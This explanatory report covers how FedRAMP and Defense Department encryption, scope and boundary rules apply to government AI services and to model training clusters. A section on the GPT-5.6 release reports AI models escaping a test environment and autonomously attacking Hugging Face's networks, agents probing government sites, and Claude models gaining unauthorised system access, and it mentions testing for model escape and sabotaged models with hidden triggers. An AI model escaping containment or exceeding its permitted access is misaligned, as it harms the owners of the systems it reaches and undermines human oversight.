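- The API offers the main GPT models but not the specialised ones for images, speech, transcription, real-time conversation or life science.
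- Web search is "offline", which means that the service searches OpenAI's stored copies of web pages. Results may be older than the live page.
- On an iPhone, users can sign in only through a browser.

Software that calls the API must use a separate government address. If an agency's program sends a request to the commercial address by mistake, it gets an error, but by then it may already have sent the prompt to a system outside the FedRAMP service. An agency can avoid this by blocking the commercial address on its own network.

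OpenAI promises not to train models on customer data and applies the same retention rules as in ChatGPT Enterprise. Its guide does not cover who holds the encryption keys or which cryptographic modules the service uses. FedRAMP's 2026 rules recommend validated modules at this level but do not require them, so an agency planning to put CUI into ChatGPT should ask OpenAI for its record of modules and check the certificate numbers.

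### OpenAI's models on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

For FedRAMP High and Impact Level 5, OpenAI directs customers to AWS GovCloud. On 25 June 2026, AWS announced approval at both levels for OpenAI's GPT models, OpenAI's GPT OSS models (whose weights anyone can download) and Nvidia's Nemotron models.

According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the models run on an inference system called Mantle that has "zero operator access". Taken at face value, this means Amazon's administrators cannot log in to the machines that process prompts. That would reduce the exposure of prompts in memory, which the encryption rules do not address. But AWS's notice does not describe how Mantle keeps administrators out or whether it encrypts memory. If the protection depends only on disabling logins, an intruder who finds a software flaw could still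 read prompts. A mission owner should ask AWS for the design before relying on this claim.

The notice also does not cover encryption keys, so a mission owner has to find out how the rest of its AWS setup provides the key control that Impact Level 5 calls for.

OpenAI lists Codex in GovCloud at High and Level 5, but the AWS notice names only models. The authorization probably covers the models in Amazon's cloud, while some of the Codex software runs on the programmer's computer. Anthropic treats its equivalent tool, Claude Code, this way and lists it at the same level as the customer's cloud region. Under this arrangement, the agency itself has to secure the programmer's computer, including any source code the agent keeps there.

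ChatGPT Gov is an older option that the agency hosts on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI recommends ChatGPT Gov for sensitive work but omits it from its table of levels. Its level presumably depends on the Azure environment the agency chooses, and the evidence about encryption would then be in Microsoft's authorization package. FedRAMP's reviewers struggled to learn how Microsoft protected traffic inside GCC High, so an agency has reason to ask early about traffic between servers.

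### Claude for Government

Claude for Government is an Anthropic desktop application that connects to a dedicated environment inside Palantir's FedRAMP High boundary, so FedRAMP's marketplace lists it under Palantir's name. Palantir's FedStart programme lets other companies run their software inside an environment that Palantir has already taken through assessment.

When Anthropic joined Palantir's FedStart program in April 2025, the plan was to host the Claude application on Google Cloud and run the model through either Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI (Business Wire, *Anthropic Joins Palantir's FedStart Program to Deploy Claude Application*). An analyst's prompt could therefore pass through software or machines belonging to Anthropic, Palantir, Google and possibly Amazon. To identify which module encrypts each link, a reviewer should first find out where the model runs now.

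According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, conversations stay on the user's own computer. Requests pass through the service to the model, and the service records metadata about each request but not its text. Project files also stay on the local disk, where Claude reads them as needed, and the service keeps no index of them.

Little conversation text therefore remains on the server, so protecting conversations at rest depends mainly on disk encryption on the agency's laptops. A stolen laptop without it would expose every conversation stored there. Government laptops usually have disk encryption, but an assessment of Palantir's cloud would not establish that a particular agency has turned it on. An agency also loses chat history if a laptop fails and nobody has backed it up. Investigators who want to read a conversation need the laptop itself, because the central log that Anthropic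 offers administrators records sign-ins and configuration changes but no conversation text.

Anthropic lets customers of its commercial platform encrypt stored data with their own keys. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that a customer's key protects only data written after an administrator enables it, and that earlier chats and files stay under Anthropic's keys. The government application mostly avoids this problem by not storing conversations on the server.

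Some traffic leaves the boundary. When a user searches the web, Claude rewrites the query to remove identifying details, and by default it shows the user the exact text and waits for approval. The service then sends the query to an outside search company that has agreed not to keep it. Even a query without names can reveal what an office is working on, so an administrator must acknowledge a notice of this risk before turning search on. Connections to Microsoft 365 and other tools go directly from the user's device rather than through the service.

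Claude for Government has no web or mobile version. Anthropic added Claude Code and Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks, to it in July 2026 as a public beta. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) says that sensitive operations on Anthropic's side need approval from two people. This partly addresses the insider problem from earlier sections, since a rogue employee could not carry out such an operation alone.

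### Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds

Claude reached FedRAMP High and DoD Impact Levels 4 and 5 on AWS GovCloud in June 2025. The first approved versions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). In April, civilian agencies using Vertex AI could already run the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AWS authorises each model in GovCloud separately, so GovCloud customers may wait for a model that other agencies already have.

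Anthropic also directs customers with data under ITAR, the export rules for military technology, to Bedrock in GovCloud. For ordinary CUI outside the Defense Department, Anthropic considers any of its FedRAMP High routes suitable. It also offers a third-party attestation for its commercial Claude Enterprise product, but this is not a government authorization.

Claude on Vertex AI has had FedRAMP High and Impact Level 2 approval since April 2025. The customer must use Assured Workloads, Google's set of controls for regulated data. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI* (2025) described these approvals as groundwork for Level 5. More than a year later, Anthropic lists no Level 5 approval for Claude on Vertex AI.

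For classified work, Anthropic offers national security customers separate "Claude Gov" models. They run on Bedrock in Amazon's Secret region (Impact Level 6) and its Top Secret regions. The ordinary Claude models are not included, and Claude for Government is only in a classified pilot. Customers have to ask their AWS account team for details, including which version they would get.

### Gemini on Google's cloud

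Google makes the model and runs the cloud, so a customer can get the evidence about encryption from fewer companies. Google Cloud automatically encrypts stored data with FIPS 140 validated encryption and keeps the keys in its own key management system. Customers can control the keys through Cloud KMS. Google Cloud also encrypts traffic inside a customer's virtual network automatically, and connections to Google's APIs use TLS 1.2 or later. Customers must protect other connections that pass through equipment they control, such as a load balancer or a virtual private network.

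Google describes its encryption in more detail than OpenAI does, but not enough to show whether it meets the Level 5 rules, which allow a provider's key service only if the NSA has approved it. Google's description does not mention such an approval. The list of authorised services also includes Cloud HSM, for keys in hardware security modules, and Cloud External Key Manager, for keys held outside Google. A cautious mission owner could use External Key Manager to keep physical possession of the master key. Google's description covers data at rest and in transit but not data in use.

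Google's approach to separating customers is harder to reconcile with DISA's Level 5 rule on physical separation from nonfederal tenants. Assured Workloads "does not rely on physical infrastructure distinct from its public cloud data centers" and instead separates government workloads with software, which Google calls a software-defined community cloud. DISA nevertheless granted the Level 5 authorization in 2022.

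DISA probably accepted software isolation, since Google advertises the efficiency of shared infrastructure and refers to "logical segmentation". Alternatively, Google may reserve certain servers for federal customers inside those shared data centres, which the rule would allow. If DISA did accept software isolation, it has not held labs to the strict reading of the rule, which requires separate accelerators for Level 5 models, and military prompts might run on chips that also serve the public. A mission owner who objects should ask for dedicated hardware in the contract, because the Level 5 label alone does not guarantee it.

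Google is not allowed to share its Level 5 package, so a government customer has to request it from DISA. For FedRAMP High, Google Cloud supplies a matrix of customer responsibilities under a non-disclosure agreement, and the customer must use a product called Data Boundary.

Google also sells an air-gapped version of its infrastructure, Google Distributed Cloud, which works without a connection to Google's network. It would suit a closed classified network, but it is not on Google's list of Level 5 services.

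### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's portal for unclassified AI tools, open to a workforce of about three million. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, says every tool on the portal is certified for CUI and Level 5. Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users at the end of August.

ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. Grok comes from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, and the product carries SpaceX's Starshield AI name. The Department of War announced Grok for Government as accredited for CUI at Level 5. The department's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* records that it signed the agreement for Grok soon after the portal opened, so deployment took roughly eight months.

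ChatGPT Mil also took longer than planned. Work began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected a launch in early July. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a defence official as saying that CUI cannot go into a commercial model, so engineers built a separate environment. A former official called the preparation "arduous". The team has to find computing resources, track users and their security conditions, and assemble the data the model will use. Neither official described the encryption or said who controls the keys to saved chats and files. An office that wants to use customised versions of ChatGPT with its own documents should ask whether it will get its own key.

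The delay left military users with an older model than civilian agencies had. ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, with GPT-5.6 Terra promised soon, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. OpenAI's Moderate service had offered civilian agencies the GPT-5.6 models since July. ChatGPT Mil includes chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, with more features to follow.

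Gemini checks its answers against Google Search, while ChatGPT Mil searches stored material that OpenAI can refresh. This offline search should keep working if the department cuts its network off from the internet, as Level 5 requires. It also avoids sending a query to an outside search engine each time someone asks a question, but its answers may be out of date.

### Models with downloadable weights

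Claude and Meta's Llama came to AWS GovCloud in June 2025. FedScoop reported that AWS was the first cloud provider with that level of authorization for either model. Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's GPT OSS followed a year later.

The developers of these three model families publish the weights, so an agency can run a model on its own approved servers instead of using Amazon's service. This lets the agency hold all the keys and keep its prompts away from any outside AI service, but it must also do the work Amazon would otherwise do, from patching the software to recording its cryptographic modules.

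Anyone can download the original Llama weights, so an agency running Llama in GovCloud doesn't need to keep them secret. It still needs to protect its prompts, the model's answers and any version it has fine-tuned on its own documents.

### Agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop (2026) names them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reflection is an American AI start-up, and Oracle, like Microsoft and Amazon, sells cloud computing.

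The agreements cover "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments". DISA's public guide has no Level 7, so a bidder cannot look up IL7 encryption requirements there. The department presumably uses "IL7" as a label for networks above Secret.

*The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* says the companies "will provide resources" to deploy their products. It does not establish that OpenAI's or Google's models were already running on Secret networks in May, or identify which cloud would host each one. OpenAI's own table of levels stops at Level 5. The agreements show that the department wants these models for classified work, but they are weaker evidence of availability than an entry in a list of authorised services.

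Anthropic was absent from the agreements, although it was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks, according to its chief executive's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Military and intelligence users were already relying on Claude for work such as intelligence analysis when the department decided to stop using it.

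### The supply-chain designation

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In letters dated 3 March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It had never done this to an American company before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

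Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March, because the department had used two different laws. The cases have gone in opposite directions:

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| March and April | Temporarily blocks a wider government ban on Claude | Refuses to suspend the designation while it hears the case |
| 27 August | Rules one designation unlawful | |
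| 25 September | | Upholds the other designation, 2-1 |

Anthropic's victory in California did not bring Claude back to the Pentagon, because the designation in the Washington case stayed in force throughout. That designation rests on section 4713 of Title 41, a procurement law. According to the D.C. Circuit's April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), as reported in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the department had ended its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude from its systems, and forbidden contractors to use Anthropic as a subcontractor on its work. Plans to add Claude to GenAI.mil also collapsed.

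For users, the position after the September ruling is roughly this:

| User | Can it use Claude? |
|---|---|
| A military office | No |
| A defence contractor, as a direct part of its work for the department | No |
| The same contractor, in other work | Yes |
| A civilian agency, or a state or local government | Yes |

Amodei (2026) set out this narrow reading in *Where things stand with the Department of War* the day after the letter arrived, and MeriTalk described the same split for contractors in April. The difficult cases lie between the second and third rows. A company that builds Claude into software for the Army is using it as a direct part of the contract, while one that uses Claude to schedule its own staff meetings probably is not. If a contractor's programmers use Claude Code to write software for the Army, the designation very likely applies, even though the Army never receives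 Claude itself. Contractors also need to check their suppliers, since another company's product may send text to Claude in the background.

The designation did not cancel Claude's cloud approvals. Anthropic still lists Claude in Bedrock at Impact Level 5 and its Gov models in the Secret region. A provisional authorization does not require the Defense Department to buy from every company whose models run in the authorised cloud. Customers outside the department can still use those regions if they have access, possibly including the Energy Department's national laboratories, where Amodei reported that Anthropic had deployed its models.

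A military office that had built an application on Claude in GovCloud had to replace the model. The change is easier if the new model is also in Bedrock, because the office can keep much of its network, storage and encryption key setup. OpenAI's models gained approval there only in late June, more than three months after the designation. The office also has to retest its application, since a prompt that worked well with one model may work badly with another. The public record does not show which models have replaced Claude on Secret networks.

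### The release of GPT-5.6 to agencies

In early August 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* reported that agencies could use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's FedRAMP service. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had recently been part of a group of OpenAI models that escaped a testing environment and autonomously attacked the networks of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

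Some agencies received the models earlier than the article suggests, which places the government release weeks after the attack. OpenAI dates federal access to 10 July, one day after the public release. The Department of Health and Human Services received the models in late July and made several of them, including Sol, available to all staff. By then, the head of FedRAMP, Pete Waterman, had publicly criticised the approach to security behind the attack. He told a conference on 23 July, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace", referring to companies that work that way.

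OpenAI nevertheless kept its place in that marketplace. A source familiar with the release told Nextgov/FCW that FedRAMP certifications apply to the listed cloud service, and OpenAI made the new models available under its existing certification. FedRAMP had assessed how OpenAI runs ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, including access controls and data protection. The attack began in a testing environment, which agencies do not use. Encrypting every prompt properly does not prevent a model from attacking other computers when someone gives it the means.

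This was not the only such incident. In September, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure about its agents' activity on government sites. On 30 July, Anthropic had reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies' products still appear on their own lists of authorised offerings.

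There is a reasonable case for keeping the two questions separate. What a model can do depends heavily on its tools and permissions. A model in a chat window can give bad advice but has few ways to attack anything, while the same model in Codex can run code. The agency official who signs the ATO considers how the agency will configure the product, so is better placed than FedRAMP to decide which tools to allow. A certification that depended on model behaviour would also be hard to keep current because labs release new models every few months.

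The weakness in this argument is that the official needs evidence about the model, and a package about the hosting service may not contain any. The lab's own documents can provide some. Claude for Government, for example, runs the model's commands inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, and administrators can limit which internet hosts those commands can reach. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on that limit alone to protect a private network. By default, Claude can run commands without asking the user, except in its chat tab, so an agency that wants a person to approve each command has to change the setting.

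The preparation of models for GenAI.mil appears to go further. According to the former official who spoke to Nextgov/FCW, while DISA builds the environment, the NSA looks for ways attackers could break in and ways the model could escape. Testing for escape treats the model as a possible threat, which FedRAMP's encryption controls do not do. The results of that test are not public, and it would not cover a civilian agency's own setup. An agency that lets GPT-5.6 Sol run code should arrange a similar test before connecting it to important systems.

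## Do these controls reach the clusters where models are trained?

These controls mostly do not reach training clusters. If a lab trains a model on a commercial cluster that never holds government data, neither FedRAMP nor the Defense Department's cloud rules require it to encrypt anything there. The requirement begins roughly when someone copies the weights into a government service, and even then the rules protect the agency's data more firmly than the weights. The controls do apply to a training cluster when the training uses agency or classified data.

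FedRAMP's scoping rules do not mention training clusters or model weights, so this answer is based on their general wording, and parts of the answer are open to dispute.

### FedRAMP's scope test

Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider must include in its assessment every "information resource" that meets either of these conditions:

- It is likely to handle federal customer data.
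- It is likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of federal customer data that the service handles.

The resources that meet either condition make up the cloud service offering, and the rest of the company stays outside.

FedRAMP (2026) defines most of the terms broadly. Information resources include hardware, software, code, staff and policies, and "handle" covers anything a person or machine might do with information. "Likely" means a reasonable degree of probability in context. "Federal customer data" is narrower, covering what an agency or its authorised users upload, store or otherwise supply to a cloud service, but not account information or the usage records that the provider generates.

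Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge general dataset. A cluster used only for pre-training does not meet the first condition, because agency prompts never go there. The dataset may include federal web pages that the lab copied, but no agency supplied them as a customer.

The second condition is harder to dismiss because an agency might run a model that someone had sabotaged in training, as in the earlier example of a hidden trigger phrase. If that model can edit files or send messages, it could corrupt or leak the agency's documents, so the argument for including the training cluster gets stronger as agencies give models more tools.

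The argument is still weak under the present wording, which requires a likely effect, not just a possible one. FedRAMP also wrote the rules to keep assessments narrow. Its 2025 draft, *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard*, proposed excluding any resource that neither handles federal information nor is likely to affect it. Schellman reads the final version the same way and adds that FedRAMP does not want providers to spend time and money hardening services outside the scope.

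The provider first defines the boundary of the service it submits for certification. It must document the information flows for everything inside that boundary, so an agency can see from the certification package where the lab's government service ends. A lab may add a supplement about its training security, but it must keep this material separate, and FedRAMP does not certify what the supplement describes.

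The rules also have a middle category, the "third-party information resource", which covers any resource not entirely inside the assessed scope. Despite the name, a lab's own cluster could be one. If the service uses such a resource and the scope test applies to it, the provider must document how and why it uses the resource and what it has done to reduce the risk to federal customer data, but the rule does not require encryption. An assessor who took the sabotage argument seriously could ask for this documentation for the training cluster.

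Existing services still have some time to adopt the test. *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives 1 February 2028 as the end date for every grace period under the new rules.

### "Everything that supports it"

A table in DISA's January 2025 guide sets the boundary by type of service. For rented infrastructure, the boundary includes the network, storage, computing platforms and hypervisors (programs that divide one machine among several customers). A platform service adds virtual machines, operating systems and platform applications. For software as a service, the boundary includes the final application "and everything that supports it".

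On its own, that phrase could include a training cluster, since a chat service needs a trained model, but it would then also include the factory that made the chips. The sentence that introduces the table is narrower, because it refers to infrastructure "directly supporting" the offering. The other items in the table all run while customers use the service, so a cluster that finished its work months earlier does not fit well among them.

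The same passage supports a better argument for a wide boundary. DISA divides the provider's boundary into the offering and the provider organisation, which it describes as having a corporate network, facilities, servers and applications. A lab that runs its own service for the military is the provider, so its training cluster might belong to the organisation's part of the boundary.

Even then, little would change for encryption, because DISA's rule on encrypting stored data applies to Defense Department data, and a commercial pre-training cluster has none. DISA probably included the organisation because an offering inherits its company's policies, security controls and remaining risks, so an assessor needs to know about them.

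### A component inside a service

Anthropic tells government customers that AI models are "software components, not cloud services", and that customers maintain compliance through the platform that hosts the model. This matches how FedRAMP treats other software. For example, according to FedRAMP's page on its scope, when an agency installs an independent vendor's application in its own part of a cloud, the programme covers the cloud but not the application.

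Anthropic's description explains why Claude has no FedRAMP certificate of its own, but a copy of Claude can still be in scope. Software that runs inside an assessed service is an information resource, so Amazon must include the copy of Claude in its government cloud in its assessment submission, but not Anthropic's copies elsewhere.

### Are the weights federal customer data?

A lab's ordinary weights are not federal customer data, because the lab supplies them and the agency does not own them. They therefore get less protection than an agency's prompt stored on the same disk.

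FedRAMP requires validated cryptographic modules at Class D only where the cryptography protects federal customer data, so a provider could encrypt the weights with an unvalidated module and still comply.

The incident-reporting rules have the same limit. A provider must tell FedRAMP about an incident that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that providers no longer have to report a "potential" loss. If thieves copied a model from a lab's training cluster, the lab would not have to report the theft to FedRAMP. A theft from the government server would probably be reportable, because an intruder who could copy the weights there could very likely read prompts too.

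The weights might instead count as system data. Cloudaware's *SC-28(1) Cryptographic Protection (L)(M)(H)* reproduces the older FedRAMP value for the control on encrypting stored data. That value covered all components that store "Federal data or system data" needing protection at the Moderate or High level. Weights fit the ordinary meaning of system data reasonably well, since the service cannot run without them and changing them changes its answers.

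The level of protection the weights need is less obvious. An agency would suffer little direct harm if someone stole a commercial model, but it could suffer serious harm if someone altered the model it relies on. The risk of alteration is enough to bring the weights under the older text. Because SC-28(1) requires protection against both disclosure and modification, a provider that included the weights to prevent tampering would also have to keep them secret.

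The current text lets the provider choose which information to encrypt. NIST's explanation of the parent control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-28 Protection of Information at Rest*, covers system information as well as users' information. An assessor could cite this explanation to challenge a provider that left model weights off its list, but FedRAMP sets no value for the assessor to enforce.

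Many providers will encrypt the weights anyway, because encrypting a whole storage system is easier than picking out the files that contain agency data. An agency that wants a guarantee should still check whether the provider's record for SC-28(1) lists the weights.

Weights copied into the government cloud are inside the assessed system, so its general controls apply to them, even though the lab still owns them and they do not become federal customer data. One of these controls, SC-7(10), applies only at Class D. It requires the provider to prevent the "exfiltration of information" and to test for it, and it is not limited to customer data. This may be the most useful control in the High baseline for protecting weights, because it also covers an intruder who copies them, already decrypted, from a running server. The provider decides how often to run the tests.

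If an agency uploads a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama, to its own cloud account, the weights may not count as federal customer data, even though the agency supplied them. FedRAMP's note to the definition limits the term to data that agencies own, and a licence to use Llama is not ownership. Under either reading, the agency needs to know that nobody has altered its copy.

### Four kinds of training system

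The table applies the rules to four systems that people might loosely call "where the model is trained".

| System | Is encryption mandatory? | Main rules | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pre-training cluster with no government data | No | FedRAMP's scope test and DISA's boundary table | High for FedRAMP, slightly lower for DISA |
| Weight store and release pipeline for a government service | Probably not on the lab's side | Scope test, then SC-8(1) and SC-28(1) if the systems are in scope | Low |
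| Fine-tuning on agency data in a government cloud | Yes for the data, and very probably for the new weights | SC-8(1), SC-28(1) and the module rules, plus DISA's rule on keys for military data | High for the data, moderate for the weights |
| Training on classified data | Yes, at least wherever the data leaves protected space | Level 6 rules for Secret data in a cloud, or the rules for other classified systems | High in principle, lower for links and disks inside the room |

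#### The commercial cluster

A pre-training cluster could come into scope if the lab used it differently. If a contract let the lab train on an agency's prompts, the cluster would handle federal customer data and meet the first condition. It would also meet that condition if the lab used idle training machines to answer agency prompts. FedRAMP High does not require separate hardware for government customers, so this is possible, but the lab would have to include those machines in its assessment.

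Shared administration can also bring part of a lab's other systems into scope. If one login system controls both the training cluster and the government service, someone who took it over could reach agency data, so the login system is in scope. Using the same login system does not by itself bring the training cluster into scope.

When a lab rents its training cluster from a FedRAMP-certified cloud, the certification covers the cloud company's service but does not require the lab, as a commercial customer, to turn on every encryption option for its own files.

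#### The weight store and release pipeline

After training, a lab stores the weights and uses a release pipeline, a set of programs that packages a model, tests it and sends it to the servers that will run it. Neither the weight store nor the pipeline needs to hold agency data, but an intruder who controls them could replace the model that agencies use or add malicious code to the software that loads it.

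Whether the pipeline is in scope depends largely on how the lab connects it to the government service. If the pipeline can install a new model there without further checks, the lab can hardly deny that it is likely to affect agency data, and an assessor should expect it to be in scope. The lab has a much stronger case for leaving the pipeline out if staff on the government side fetch each package, verify its digital signature and test it before use. The signature proves who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. It helps less if an intruder can also use the signing key, so the lab would have to protect that key separately.

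For services on the newer 20x route, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) cover part of this process. A provider must log and monitor changes to its service and, where reasonable, make them by redeploying version-controlled resources instead of editing a running machine. A lab could satisfy both requirements while storing its weights unencrypted.

The release of a new model also gives assessors a chance to examine the pipeline. FedRAMP distinguishes routine changes from "transformative" ones, which introduce substantial new risks and need an in-depth assessment. As with DISA's rule on significant changes, a model that gains the ability to run code is more likely to qualify than one that only gives slightly better answers.

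If an assessor puts the weight store in scope, SC-28(1) applies to it, but the lab still decides which information to encrypt. The lab could argue that signatures address the risk to the agency. That argument would be weak because the control requires protection against disclosure as well as modification, though only for the information on the provider's list.

#### Fine-tuning on agency data

When an agency fine-tunes a model on its own data in a High service, the controls reach the machines that do the training. Suppose the agency uploads 50,000 benefit decisions. These files are federal customer data, so the provider must protect them on disk and in transit, and any cryptography it uses for this must come from validated modules or their update streams. The accelerators are in scope because they handle the data. As with prompts, the provider has to decrypt the files before the accelerators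 can use them.

The status of the new weights is a little less certain. As with the spilled maintenance report, the model may be able to reproduce passages from its training files. But the service created the weights, while FedRAMP's definition refers to material that an agency uploads, stores or supplies. "Stores" probably covers a model that the agency keeps in its account, and such a model is quite unlike the metadata and telemetry that FedRAMP excludes.

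DISA's ownership rule is clearer because it covers data that military users create in a service. A model that an Army office fine-tunes should therefore count as the Defense Department's data, which would make it subject to the rule on customer-held keys.

The base model complicates this, because the lab still has rights in it. Some services avoid the problem by saving the results of fine-tuning in an adapter, a small file of adjustments that the server applies to the base weights. The agency can then hold the key to the adapter while the provider holds the key to the base model. If the service instead saves a complete new set of weights, the contract should specify who may copy or delete it. The contract should also cover checkpoints, the copies that a training program saves so that it can restart after a failure. They may contain the same memorised text, and people easily forget to delete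 them.

Responsibility also depends on how the agency trains the model. If a military office rents bare machines and runs its own training software, DISA's second boundary table makes the office, as mission owner, responsible for the virtual machines, the application, its storage and any encryption the office manages. If the office uses a finished fine-tuning service, the provider is responsible for most of this.

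The rules still apply if an agency sends its files to a lab's ordinary commercial cluster, unless the files are already public or otherwise not sensitive. The cluster would be handling federal customer data, and the agency would be using an uncertified service for work within FedRAMP's scope.

#### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the article's warning that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models.

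Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be trained on the classified material in an accredited data centre. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that the Defense Department would keep ownership of the data and that company staff would need clearances to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also describes training on copies in a secure data centre. These reports do not describe a cluster already in operation.

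If the data is Secret and the cluster is a cloud service, the Level 6 rules described earlier apply to the whole enclave, including the accelerators. As before, it is unclear what they require for disks and links inside the approved room. If the data is Top Secret, or the department builds the cluster as its own system rather than as a cloud service, DISA's guide for cloud providers may not apply, but other rules for classified systems will.

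These rules would cover the copy in the secure data centre and any resulting weights, but not the commercial cluster where the company trained the original model.

### From checkpoint to government server

The table tracks the weights of a hypothetical model that a lab trains on its own cluster and then offers through a cloud authorized at FedRAMP High. It shows how the 2026 rules apply to those weights if the lab's pipeline is out of scope.

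| Where the weights are | Is there a duty to encrypt them? |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint on the training cluster | No |
| The lab's weight store | No |
| The release pipeline, before it sends the file | No |
| **On the way into the government cloud** | **Cryptographic protection begins here, under SC-8(1)** |
| On disk in the government cloud | Yes, if the provider has included weights in its list for SC-28(1) |
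| On the way from storage to an inference server | SC-8(1) applies again |
| In the accelerator's memory | No |
| Saved again after an agency fine-tunes them | Very probably, because they now contain agency information |

At this point, SC-8(1) allows the provider to only detect changes, so a digital signature would satisfy the control even though anyone intercepting the traffic could read the weights. Few companies would send a valuable model that way, because an ordinary TLS connection also keeps the file secret with little extra effort.

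The exact point where SC-8(1) starts to apply is also debatable, because the transfer begins on the lab's network, outside the boundary, and the government cloud's provider can control only its own end. The provider can refuse unencrypted connections, which in practice protects the whole transfer. If someone carries the weights in on a drive, SC-8(1) fits poorly and the controls on storage media matter more.

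A careful provider will have encrypted the file at every step after the transfer except in memory. This encryption does not affect the first three rows, where the lab may hold many copies of the same weights, so a thief can ignore the government server and look for the least protected copy.

### Who runs the service

When a lab runs its own government service, the scope test applies directly to the lab. OpenAI provides the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT Enterprise itself, so it has to decide which of its engineers, login systems and release tools could affect agency data. An assessor can get answers about the pipeline from the people at OpenAI who built it. Anthropic may soon be in the same position, because it is seeking FedRAMP Moderate for Claude Enterprise through the 20x route, though it has given no date.

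If a cloud company serves the model, that company is the provider and the lab is a supplier. For Claude or GPT models in Bedrock, Amazon must account for the copies it runs. The assessor sees what Amazon knows about the lab, which may be limited to what the lab must disclose under its contract with Amazon. Fortune (2026) describes a similar division in classified work, where Palantir and AWS agreed in 2024 to operate the platforms and cloud services that hosted the AI.

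An assessor can therefore examine more of a lab when the lab runs the service itself, but the encryption is not necessarily better. OpenAI's own service is at FedRAMP Moderate, while Bedrock in GovCloud is at FedRAMP High.

Google trains Gemini and runs the cloud that serves it to agencies, but that does not put Gemini's training in scope, because FedRAMP assesses offerings rather than companies. A Google training cluster is subject to the same test as any other company's. However, Gemini's weights move from one part of Google to another, so no outside buyer demands evidence before accepting them.

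Google's training and government services are also more likely to share infrastructure. If they use the same login systems, network controls or storage software, those shared parts are in scope for the government service, and training would benefit from their protection. Google's public description of its cloud encryption covers customers' data, so it does not establish how Google stores its own model checkpoints. DISA's reference to the provider organisation applies most broadly to Google, because the whole company is the provider, but DISA's encryption rule still covers only the department's data.

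### What the developer controls require

The best case for extending the controls to training starts from Anthropic's description of a model as a software component. If that description is right, the lab is the developer of a system component, and the High baseline has several controls on developers that apply whether or not their machines hold agency data. The main ones are in FedRAMP's *System and Services Acquisition (SA)* family. The right-hand column below shows how an assessor might apply them to a model.

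| Control | What the developer must do | Possible meaning for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| SA-10 | Control changes and track security flaws | Record changes to training code and released weights |
| SA-11 | Test the component, keep the results and correct flaws | Test each model for security problems before release |
| SA-11(2) | Analyse threats and vulnerabilities | Consider how someone might poison the training data |
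| SA-15 | Follow a documented process and protect the integrity of changes to tools | Document the training process and restrict who can alter it |
| SA-17, at Class D only | Produce a design specification and security architecture | Explain which safeguards belong to the model and which to the service around it |

SA-4 also requires the contract for a component to describe the environment where the developer built it. Together, these controls could give an assessor a fair picture of how a lab trains and releases its models. They would help most against sabotage, the risk to agencies that best justifies examining the training cluster.

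Under the requirements in the table, a lab doesn't have to encrypt its model's weights or keep them secret, so it could publish them and still comply with every row.

Other controls in the NIST catalogue come closer to covering training clusters. SA-3(1) would require protection for "preproduction environments" in proportion to the risk, and a training cluster could reasonably count as one. SA-10(6) would require procedures to ensure that updates arrive exactly as the developer's master copy specifies. SA-10(1) is the integrity check that CNSS includes for national security systems. FedRAMP assigns none of the three to any class. Adding SA-3(1) to Class D would be a simple way to start covering training clusters, but FedRAMP would also need to specify encryption if it wanted more than general protection.

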